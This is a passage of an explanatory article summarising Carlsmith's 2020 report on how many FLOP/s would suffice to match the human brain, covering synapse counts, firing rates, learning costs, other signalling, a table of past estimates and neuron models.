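# How much computing power would match the human brain: the FLOP/s estimates and the case for 10^15

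## What the question asks and what FLOP/s measure

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concludes that a computer performing 10^15 floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) is more likely than not fast enough to do any cognitive task the human brain can do, given the right software. That speed is a million billion simple arithmetic operations every second. He thinks it unlikely (under 10%) that more than 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times as much, is required. Both probabilities are degrees of belief. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, there is no consensus on the question in neuroscience or elsewhere, and he describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

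Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The organisation makes grants related to the risks of advanced AI and wanted a better idea of when AI systems might be able to do what people do. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had approached that question by asking when hardware would match the brain. The project grew out of some arguments about the brain's computing power suggested by Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but the conclusions are Carlsmith's own. He worked in FLOP/s mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who was studying when it would become feasible to train different kinds of AI system, used brain-based FLOP/s figures as an input to her framework. He consulted more than 30 specialists and published notes of many of the conversations,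 including Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*.

### Counting arithmetic

A floating point number is a number in a computer's version of scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a base raised to a power. On paper, 6.02 × 10^23 has that form. One floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOPs is the plural, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, though many writers use "flops" for both. A rate of 10^15 FLOP/s is also called one petaFLOP/s.

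For scale, Nvidia's V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 at the time and performed up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could in theory reach 10^15. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture. Training it took about 10^19 FLOPs, a billion times more. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would classify the picture in ten microseconds and complete the training in a little under three hours. The brain estimates cover only the computation needed to run an existing system, as in classifying a picture, and exclude the computation needed to create it, as in training.

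FLOPs also differ in precision. Computers store floating point numbers in 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits. Arithmetic in a shorter format takes fewer resources, but the numbers have fewer significant digits and a narrower range. A V100 can perform eight times as many 16-bit operations per clock cycle as 32-bit ones, so its rated speed depends heavily on the precision used. Carlsmith's definition of a FLOP doesn't specify a precision. This matters little for estimates that span many powers of ten, but it matters more for a bound based on energy, because that calculation depends directly on the number of bits.

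### Memory, bandwidth and an assumption

Besides arithmetic units, a computer needs memory to hold numbers and bandwidth, the rate at which it can move them between memory and the arithmetic units or from one chip to another. Without these, the arithmetic units sit idle, whatever their rated speed. Carlsmith grants that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. For example, storing the strength of every synapse in Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

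To isolate the arithmetic, Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and bandwidth to use all its FLOP/s, and that there are no significant overheads. He also assumes that the other resources are not unrealistically abundant. This rules out a machine with limitless memory that stores the right response to every possible input in a giant table and looks each one up with almost no arithmetic.

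Because of this assumption, the 10^15 figure alone is not enough to conclude that a particular machine, such as ten V100s, could do a brain's work.

The estimates assume only that an ordinary, non-quantum computer with enough FLOP/s could carry out the same tasks as the brain. They do not assume that the brain itself does arithmetic. A computer can forecast a storm by doing enough multiplications, although the storm does none. It is therefore no objection to a FLOP/s estimate that brains have no standard clock, that they work in parallel, or that much of what goes on in them is analogue and noisy. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, among others, have expressed scepticism about the premise. Carlsmith takes it as widely shared and does not defend it.

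### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Azevedo and colleagues (2009) found that the adult male brain has an average of 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion, and about as many other cells. Carlsmith relies on this count and rounds the number of neurons to 10^11. A neuron has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites that receive most of its inputs, and a long axon that carries signals away. The axon branches at its far end and meets other neurons, usually on their dendrites, at junctions called synapses. The number of synapses is less certain. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) puts it at roughly 10^14 to 10^15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

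Pumps in a neuron's membrane maintain a voltage between the inside and outside of the cell. If that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. They drift across a very narrow gap, bind to the next neuron and push its voltage up or down. Together, these pushes determine whether and when the next neuron spikes, a process called its firing decision.

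Most estimates of the brain's computing power are based on counting the arrivals of spikes at synapses. Carlsmith calls each arrival a "spike through synapse". Because an axon branches widely, a single spike produces thousands of these events. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of each event as a synaptic weight, a number that is larger for a stronger connection and can be excitatory or inhibitory.

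Synaptic weights change over several timescales, depending partly on the past activity of the two neurons each synapse connects. This process, called synaptic plasticity, is a large part of how the brain learns. Neurons also change how responsive they are to inputs, and synapses grow and die. The textbook picture omits other kinds of signaling. Chemicals called neuromodulators influence whole groups of neurons, and some cells pass electrical signals directly to each other. Glia, non-neuronal cells that biologists long thought did only maintenance, may also help process information.

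Scientists mostly don't know how these parts produce behaviour, which was one of Carlsmith's clearest impressions from his interviews. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Better recordings might not be enough. In 2017 Jonas and Kording used analogues of standard neuroscience methods to study a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a chip simple enough for engineers to understand completely. They could observe and manipulate anything in it. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

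No proof is available that a given simplification of the brain keeps everything important, or that it loses something. Carlsmith distinguishes between deciding how to do neuroscience and betting now on where neuroscience will end up, and he offers his estimates as bets of this kind.

### Which tasks, and what counts as doing them

By task performance Carlsmith means producing the right outputs for given inputs. He gives three examples of the tasks he has in mind:

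- reading a description, in English, of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour;
- reading a randomly chosen paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and producing, within a week, a review as good as an average peer reviewer's;
- reading newly written problems for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and producing answers within six hours that would earn a perfect score.

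The time limits matter because a slower machine could do the same arithmetic if it had longer. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s can do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs in the hour, about 2 × 10^19 in the six hours, and about 6 × 10^20 in the week. Each total is far larger than the 10^10 FLOPs that ResNet-152 uses to process a picture.

Whether a system performs a task doesn't depend on how it gets from input to output, or on whether it is conscious, has moral standing, or would count as the same person as a human whose brain it imitated. A system that matched the brain's task performance might or might not have these properties, and the FLOP/s figure doesn't indicate which. Where a task needs a body as well as a brain, Carlsmith asks only about the brain's share of the work.

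The question also leaves open whose brain to match. Few people could get a perfect Putnam score, and someone who could might write a poor review for *Nature*. The 10^15 figure has to be enough for each task separately, with the right software for that task. It doesn't have to be enough for a single system that can do everything any human has ever done well. Brains also vary in size, by as much as a factor of two among normal adults on one estimate that Carlsmith cites, but that is small in an argument about powers of ten, and he treats human brains as roughly interchangeable.

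### Enough, the minimum, and "equivalent"

Carlsmith distinguishes how much computing power would be enough to match the brain from the minimum needed and from how much the brain is equivalent to. He uses the example of someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. The only such bridge to learn from is made of steel. The builder could work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel, and might become confident that 100,000 are enough. The minimum is then no higher than 100,000, but the builder doesn't know how much lower it is, having studied one example without deriving the limits of efficient bridge-building.

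The brain is a working example, so a sound estimation method gives a number of FLOP/s that would be enough with the right software, including the learned weights of a trained model as well as handwritten code. That number need not be the minimum, since the most efficient way of doing a task may not resemble the brain's way. A figure is sufficient exactly when the minimum is at or below it. Carlsmith's two headline probabilities therefore imply a better than even chance that the minimum is no higher than 10^15 FLOP/s and less than a one in ten chance that it is above 10^21, with the remaining probability in between. A working example can only lower the upper bound on the minimum, not raise the lower bound, and this asymmetry affects all the evidence.

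Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, suspected that the gap between the two might be small in some cases. He expected that the brain does at least some tasks nearly optimally, using most of its resources. If he is right, data about the brain are much more direct evidence about the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

The word "equivalent" also needs a definition. The question of how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge has no answer until someone specifies whether that means bricks of the same total weight, bricks of the same total cost, or enough bricks to carry the same traffic. Carlsmith began his project thinking that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" might have a standard meaning, but he came to doubt it. In an appendix, he sorts the candidate meanings into four groups.

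Some people may mean the minimum FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. This concept is fairly clear, but brains and existing AI systems are only indirect evidence about it. It is also of little use for forecasting. If we knew that superintelligent aliens could match a human using only the FLOP/s of today's computers, we would still know very little about when human engineers will do it.

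Others want the system to work somewhat as the brain does, but it is hard to say how closely. Simulating every molecule is presumably more than anyone needs. A program that kept the division of labour between the two hemispheres, but did everything inside each by the most efficient method available, would hardly be a simulation of a brain. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with the same 6502 chip, running the video game Donkey Kong. To play the game the way the chip does, one programmer might imitate every transistor, another might start from logic gates, and a third might use a different design for the circuits that add. These approaches require different numbers of FLOP/s, and no level of description is privileged. Carlsmith credits Christiano with a useful check, which is that a good concept of FLOP/s capacity, applied to a V100, should give the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip actually performs.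 Imitating a V100 transistor by transistor would take far more than that.

A third group of concepts depends on how the system is created. These include the FLOP/s used by the first human-built system that can do the tasks, and the FLOP/s used by whatever system a search process like evolution would find. Carlsmith prefers the first of these because it bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. But estimating it requires knowing which training methods produce which abilities, which is itself a hard question.

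The last group uses other ideas from computing, such as operations per second, but "operation" has no general meaning. Ion channels in the brain open and close far more often than spikes reach synapses, and counting either event is of little use without knowing how many FLOPs would replace each one. A more promising measure is the fewest FLOP/s needed to do the most useful work that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get out of the machine. For a V100, this correctly gives 10^14. Applying it to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. Teaching and talking probably do, and rebuilding the brain into a different device probably does not, but many cases in between are unclear.

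Carlsmith makes the question easier by looking only for FLOP/s budgets that are big enough in principle to match the human brain. The budgets need not be the smallest possible, and the systems that use them need not resemble a brain or be ones that engineers could realistically find.

### Four ways to get a number

Carlsmith uses four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce its task performance. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already approximate, and scales up that system's compute to the whole brain. The limit method estimates an upper bound from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts and the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information the brain moves between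 its parts, and how fast. Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most space and weight.

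## Counting signals at synapses: the mechanistic method

In 2018 the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a real-time simulation of the human brain at the level of molecules would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, a trillion times the speed of the supercomputer Fugaku. The mechanistic method gives much smaller estimates because it leaves out most of that detail. Carlsmith decides what to leave out by looking at the signals cells send each other.

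The chemical processes inside a neuron can affect what a person says or does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that sends the same signals as the neuron when it receives the same inputs can therefore replace it, even if nothing inside the model resembles the inside of the cell. If the model of every relevant cell meets this standard, the whole model performs the brain's tasks. Meeting the standard could still take a lot of computing power, since complicated chemistry might determine which signals a cell sends.

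Carlsmith adds up the cost of three kinds of process:

total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling

Standard neuron signalling consists of firing decisions and synaptic transmission, which is what happens when a spike arrives at a synapse. Learning covers the changes experience makes to synapses and neurons. Other signalling includes neuromodulators, glia and direct electrical contact between cells. Carlsmith finds it plausible, though not at all clear, that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would cover standard signalling and learning, and that other signalling would add little.

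### How many spikes reach synapses

Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from 10^14 to 10^15. Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to see them, and because they start to decay shortly after death.

The calculation also needs the rate at which spikes arrive at each synapse. Each spike reaches all of a neuron's output synapses, so spikes arrive at the average synapse as often as the average neuron fires, provided that neurons with many output synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. Neuroscientists give firing rates in hertz (Hz), which here means spikes per second.

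Wang and colleagues (2016) found neurons in slices of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that could fire at an average rate of more than 300 Hz. But recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz. Even these may overstate the average, because the usual recording methods tend to pick out the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may fire only rarely.

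In 2003 Peter Lennie used the brain's energy supply to estimate the average firing rate in the cortex. After each spike the cell has to use energy to pump charged atoms back across its membrane, so the energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 Hz. With parameters that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses, he got 0.94 Hz. He calculated that an average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses.

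Carlsmith gives this argument the most weight and uses a range of 0.1 to 1 Hz. The research group AI Impacts had combined several kinds of evidence and suggested 0.1 to 2 Hz, while the specialists he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. An energy budget includes the silent neurons that recordings miss, but Lennie's average is for the cortex, and about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Most cerebellar neurons appear to have few synapses each, however, so they add less to this count than their share of the brain's neurons would imply.

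Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. The top of that range may be less likely than it looks, because spikes also use energy at the synapse, and a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron might not have enough energy for the higher firing rates. Carlsmith raises this possibility but doesn't work it out.

### What one spike costs

In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Artificial neural networks also multiply each input by its weight, but a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the multiplication would be by one or zero and is unnecessary. If the inputs represent firing rates instead, each one needs a multiplication and an addition. A rate summarises several spikes, though, so each spike probably still takes fewer than two FLOPs.

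The addition doesn't have to be precise. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Koch (1999) put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

At a real synapse, a spike may fail to release any neurotransmitter, and the average probability of release at a single site varies from less than 0.1 to more than 0.9. Drawing a random number for each spike to simulate this would probably take little computation, and many network models ignore the randomness. Whether the brain manipulates these probabilities in more elaborate ways is an open question.

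A spike's effect also lasts for some time, because ion channels in the receiving neuron open and then gradually close. This can determine whether two inputs that arrive close together add up to a new spike. In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on low-power circuits inspired by biology, treated the synapse as a filter that turns a brief input into a response lasting 20 milliseconds. He allowed 40 FLOPs for this response, or two per millisecond. Two specialists told Carlsmith that a model could probably summarise the time course more simply or leave it out. Carlsmith still uses 100 FLOPs per spike as his high case, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for complications he may have missed.

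The two ends of the estimate are therefore:

- low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 FLOP/s;
- high: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs per spike = 10^17 FLOP/s.

On a logarithmic scale, 10^15 FLOP/s is in the middle of the range. It would be enough for 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike per second, if each spike takes 10 FLOPs. It would be a hundred times too little if all three factors were at the top of their ranges. The range isn't a statistical interval. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike and allowed for up to a hundred times more, and he says that his choice of low and high values is not principled. His estimate for firing decisions spans the same range, depending on how detailed a model of the neuron they require.

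### Faster firing and constant updating

If neurons fire at an average of 10 Hz, between 10^15 and 10^16 spikes reach synapses every second, and synaptic transmission requires 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Even the low end of that range would take the full capacity of a 10^15 FLOP/s computer. But an average of 10 Hz would mean that Lennie's estimates are too low by a factor of ten to sixty. Several older estimates assume 100 Hz, which would add another factor of ten, but Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high.

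The estimate so far counts FLOPs at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead divide time into short steps and update every synapse at each step, even if no spike has arrived, which raises the total much more. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. At one FLOP per update, that is already 100 to 1,000 times 10^15 FLOP/s. At 100 FLOPs per update, it is 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

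Shorter time steps would require even more computation. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds between sounds. If every synapse in a human brain needed updating that often, one FLOP per update would require between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Such precision may be rare, or it may come from combining many less precise inputs, in which case it would make little difference to the total.

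A simulation can skip a synapse between spikes if the synapse's weight is constant and the effect of the last spike has died away, because the computer would only be adding zero. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) ran a large cortical simulation this way, updating neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrived. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

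Carlsmith assumes that hardware engineers can find a way to skip the computation for idle synapses. This is reasonable for estimating how much arithmetic is necessary, but a computer that spends most of its operations adding or multiplying zeros would need a rating far above 10^15 FLOP/s to perform 10^15 useful operations per second. The assumption also fails if something important keeps changing at a synapse while no spikes arrive, as it might during learning.

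### The cost of learning

The brain estimates leave out training, but they have to include learning, because learning new tasks is one of the things a human brain can do.

Some of the physical changes involved are very rare. Adults grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day. Zuo and colleagues (2005) found that over two weeks, adult mice lost and formed only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small protrusions where many synapses sit. A computer that handles at least 10^13 spikes through synapses every second could use a very large number of FLOPs on each of these events without adding much to the total.

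Changes in the strength of existing synapses are more frequent, and neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain controls them. Carlsmith uses several known learning methods to get a rough idea of how much computation these changes might require.

The simplest learning rules are Hebbian. They strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, sometimes together with a reward signal. Each update takes roughly 3 to 5 FLOPs, so if each arriving spike causes one update, learning takes a few FLOPs per spike.

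Gradient descent is the standard way to train artificial neural networks. The computer runs the network forwards to get an output and measures the error. It then works backwards to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so a network that learns continually needs about twice as much computation as one with fixed weights. Researchers dispute whether neurons could do anything like this. Node perturbation, which makes random changes and keeps those that lead to reward, takes less computation but probably needs more experience to learn than people do.

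Benna and Fusi proposed a more elaborate model of the synapse in 2016 to address a conflict between learning quickly and remembering for a long time. If synapses change easily, new learning overwrites old memories, and if they resist change, the network can't learn. In their model, each synapse has several interacting variables, some of which change quickly and others slowly, so a recent experience can alter the synapse without erasing what it stored before. Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) tried this in artificial agents that learn from reward, and it reduced the tendency to forget earlier tasks. They added 30 variables per synapse, but the running time rose only by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Carlsmith estimates, very uncertainly, that this kind of model needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single number per synapse.

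These methods, and Sarpeshkar's allowance of at least 10 FLOPs per spike for learning, fit within 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, which Carlsmith uses as his learning budget. His budget for synaptic transmission is the same size, and since he works in powers of ten, adding the two leaves the overall range unchanged.

Other learning methods, such as second-order gradient methods, would not fit. These use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, so they must account for how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. A complete table of curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, so 10^14 synapses would require 10^28 entries. In the full methods, the computation needed for each learning step therefore grows much faster than the size of the network, although some approximate versions avoid most of the extra computation. Carlsmith found no one who argued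 that the brain learns this way, or who had proposed how it could.

A less remote possibility, which the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith, is that the brain also learns by adjusting its ion channels. A neuron has many more ion channels than synapses. If learning requires a calculation for each channel, the number of spikes through synapses is the wrong starting point, and matching the brain could take much more computing power.

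Carlsmith uses energy as a rough check on how much computation learning adds. By Lennie's figures, 54% of the energy used in the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, goes to maintaining the resting voltage of neurons, producing spikes and restoring the balance of charged atoms afterwards. That leaves at most 46% for learning, which is less than standard signalling uses. If FLOPs were proportional to energy, this would suggest that learning less than doubles the total, but a process that uses hardly any energy can take a great many FLOPs to simulate.

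The argument from slowness has a similar gap, because a synapse that changes its strength only occasionally may still need frequent calculations to determine when to change. In one well-known form of plasticity, the result depends on the order in which two neurons spike within a few milliseconds of each other. If a model must track such variables at every synapse every millisecond, learning requires at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method, but he does not treat ignorance of how the brain learns as in itself a reason to expect a higher number.

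### Neuromodulators, glia and electrical signals

Some of the brain's other signals clearly affect behaviour, but they matter to the estimate only if they would add much to the computation already counted for standard signalling and learning. Carlsmith expects a signal to need less computation if it is slow, infrequent or diffuse rather than targeting particular cells.

Many neuromodulators fit this description. Neuropeptides, for example, are large molecules that neurons release into the space between cells, where they drift much farther than neurotransmitters do and affect whole populations of neurons. Releasing a single packet of them may take several hundred spikes. Most act through receptors whose effects start slowly and can last for minutes. A model could represent such a signal with a few slowly changing numbers that apply to many cells. Some effects of neuromodulators also fall under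 the learning budget, because they help control plasticity.

Glia are harder to dismiss. Mu and colleagues (2019) reported that in zebrafish, glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are not working, then make it change its behaviour. Astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse, and some respond within about 120 milliseconds, although other responses take seconds. The main reason to expect glia to add only modestly to the compute needed is that the brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if an average glial cell took as much compute to model as an average neuron, glia would at most double the total. Zhu and colleagues (2012) also estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. But one human astrocyte may be in contact with around two million synapses, and if the compute needed depends on the number of contacts,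 an estimate based on the number of cells will be too low.

Gap junctions are channels that let electrical signals pass directly from one cell to another. They are fast and precise, so the usual reasons for expecting a process to need little compute don't apply. Neuroscientists believe that they are much rarer than chemical synapses and often just synchronize groups of neurons. They could still require a lot of compute, because a gap junction passes signals continuously and a simulation might have to update it every millisecond. That is 1,000 updates per second, compared with at most about one spike per second at an ordinary synapse. If there were one gap junction for every hundred synapses and each update took one FLOP, gap junctions would require 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. This is within Carlsmith's overall range, but even the low end would equal the entire 10^15 estimate.

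Neurons also affect their neighbours through the electric fields that their activity creates. These effects are small, changing a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a neuron at rest is typically about 15 millivolts below the threshold for a spike. They also come from groups of cells and act on groups of cells. If they turned out to matter, though, simulating electric fields throughout the brain could take a lot of computing power.

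Speed, precision and frequency are sensible guides, but a complicated process can still produce a slow signal. Slow and fast processes also interact, and a model might have to update the slow variables as often as the fast ones to capture this. Carlsmith relies heavily on computational neuroscientists' view that spikes and synapses are the main carriers of information, but he acknowledges that this view could reflect old assumptions or the limits of what experimenters can measure. Until recently, for instance, the standard claim was that the brain has ten glia for every neuron.

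### Whether synapses are the right thing to count

The range could also be far too high. To illustrate this, Carlsmith applies the mechanistic method to a V100 chip as if no one knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. An investigator who allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high, because each floating point operation needs a large number of transistors.

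A similar error is possible with the brain if many neurons work together to represent a single quantity. Neurons are unreliable, and averaging over a group reduces the noise. A digital computer doesn't have this problem and could store the quantity once. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) describe evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers capture most of what the network is doing at a given moment. Carlsmith writes that this would be at the top of his list for further investigation. Using so few numbers could greatly reduce the computation needed, but working out how they change may still take a lot.

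Leaving out parts of the brain looks like a less promising way to lower the estimate. A few people are born without a cerebellum, which normally contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some of them reportedly have only mild intellectual impairment. But many have trouble with movement, and the estimate has to cover every task a human brain can do, including surgery and calligraphy. The cerebellum may also have a much smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons, so leaving it out would not necessarily lower the estimate much.

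### Other whole-brain counts

Researchers have been multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates for decades. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. He also used energy to calculate a second figure. He estimated that a nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel one millimetre, so a brain with 10 watts available for computing could move impulses a total of 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second. Assuming one synapse per millimetre, he got 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

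The weak step in Merkle's estimate is how he inferred the distance between synapses. He used the time people take to recognise an image, about 100 milliseconds, in which a signal can cross about 100 synapses one after another while travelling about 100 millimetres. But the length of one route through the brain is poor evidence of how densely synapses are spaced along the many branches of an axon. His final range, 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, also draws on a comparison with the retina.

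Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations per second assumes a firing rate of 100 Hz and five bits per signal. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10^19 calculations per second is an upper bound for simulating a particular person's brain closely enough to reproduce their personality. He allowed 1,000 calculations for each event at a synapse to cover interactions in the dendrites.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of biological detail. Carlsmith reports that their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation thought the most plausible levels were a network of spiking neurons, a model that adds the cells' detailed electrical behaviour, and one that also includes their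 metabolism. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for these three levels. The participants at such a workshop are not a representative sample of neuroscientists, and copying a brain in detail is more demanding than matching its performance.

In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) modelled groups of neurons as spheres, with the cell bodies on the surface and the connections inside. They obtained a maximum of 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s by converting the output of each spike into an equivalent number of FLOPs, and a maximum of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s by converting the amount of memory the brain can use per second. Their main simulations involved spheres of only five or ten neurons, which is weak evidence about the brain's 86 billion. They argue that the higher figure is reasonable because it would put the brain close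 to the physical limit of energy efficiency, but this shows at most that the figure is physically possible.

In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s as a unit to measure how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support. Sharma takes this value, and a range of 10^15 to 10^17, from earlier literature, including Sandberg and Bostrom, and calls the value a rough yardstick.

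| Estimate | Operations per second | Calculation or level of detail | Main reason for the size of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^14–10^15 synapses × 0.1–1 Hz × 1–100 FLOPs | Low firing rate; no cost for idle synapses |
| Merkle, synapse count | 10^16 | 10^15 synapses × 10 Hz | Higher firing rate |
| Merkle, energy | 2 × 10^15 | 10 watts ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules per synapse operation | Assumed distance between synapses |
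| Bostrom 1998 | 10^17 | 10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 Hz × 5 bits | Very high firing rate; bits counted as operations |
| Kurzweil 2005 | 10^19 | 10^14 synapses × about 100 events per second × 1,000 calculations | High event rate; large allowance for dendrites |
| Sarpeshkar 2010 | 6 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 Hz × 50 FLOPs | Filtering and learning at each spike |
| Sandberg and Bostrom 2008 | 10^15 | Populations of neurons | Groups modelled together |
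| | 10^18 | Spiking neural network | Updates at every time step |
| | 10^22 | Electrical behaviour within cells | Many parts per neuron |
| | 10^25 | Metabolism | Chemical concentrations added |
| | 10^27 | States of protein complexes | Individual complexes tracked |
| | 10^43 | Random behaviour of single molecules | Individual molecules tracked |
| Ma and Guo | 1.72 × 10^18 and 6.24 × 10^18 | Spikes or usable memory converted to FLOPs | Different unit of computation |
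| Sharma | 10^16 | Taken from earlier literature | No new calculation |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking network may be too low by their own method. Carlsmith points out that it seems inconsistent with the rest of their table, where the same approach would give 10^19 FLOP/s, from 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOPs per synapse at each step, and 1,000 steps per second.

Most of the disagreement among the synapse counts disappears if they all use the same firing rate and the same number of operations per spike. At 1 Hz and one operation per spike, Merkle's count becomes 10^15, Bostrom's 5 × 10^14, Sarpeshkar's 2.4 × 10^14 and Kurzweil's 10^14. These differ only because they assume different numbers of synapses. All four assume that the arrival of a spike at a synapse is the right event to count, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence. If that assumption is wrong, all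 four are wrong, and Sharma's figure has the same problem because of the literature he draws on. Merkle's energy calculation is somewhat more independent, since it uses neither a synapse count nor a firing rate, but its result is still a number of synapse operations, and it doesn't estimate how many FLOPs each one needs.

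## How complex a single neuron is: evidence from neuron models

The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, which is a reason to expect firing decisions to take far less computation than synaptic transmission. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the specialists Carlsmith interviewed, expected the computation for firing decisions to be negligible.

This assumes that a computer would update neurons and synapses equally often, but most models update neurons far more often. The estimate for synapses includes computation only when a spike arrives, which happens 0.1 to 1 times a second at the average synapse. A neuron's voltage changes all the time as the effects of its inputs build up and fade, and most models recalculate it at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that makes 1,000 updates a second, or 1,000 to 10,000 for every spike. These extra updates roughly offset the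 smaller number of neurons, so even a simple model of firing decisions can take as much computation as all the synapses.

Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s among 10^11 neurons gives 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10 FLOPs per millisecond. The case for 10^15 therefore depends heavily on how much computation a neuron model needs at each time step and whether it has to run at every step.

A program may not have to compute a neuron's firing decision at every time step. Paul Christiano suggested that it could accumulate the neuron's inputs over many steps and then work out which spikes they would have caused. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate includes 1,200 FLOPs for each firing decision, but apparently only when the neuron spikes. At one spike per second, that comes to 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Using the same 1,200 FLOPs every millisecond would take a thousand times as much computing power.

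### From simple units to detailed cells

The simplest models treat the neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. In many artificial neural networks, each unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which takes about one FLOP. Eugene Izhikevich's model of a spiking neuron has two equations, one for the voltage and one for a slower process that pulls the voltage back. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model uses several equations to describe how ion channels in the membrane open and close. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained a deep network to imitate one cortical cell, which takes much more computation than these simpler models.

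Carlsmith scales each of these up to 10^11 neurons:

- simple threshold unit: 1 FLOP × 100 steps per second × 10^11 neurons = 10^13 FLOP/s;
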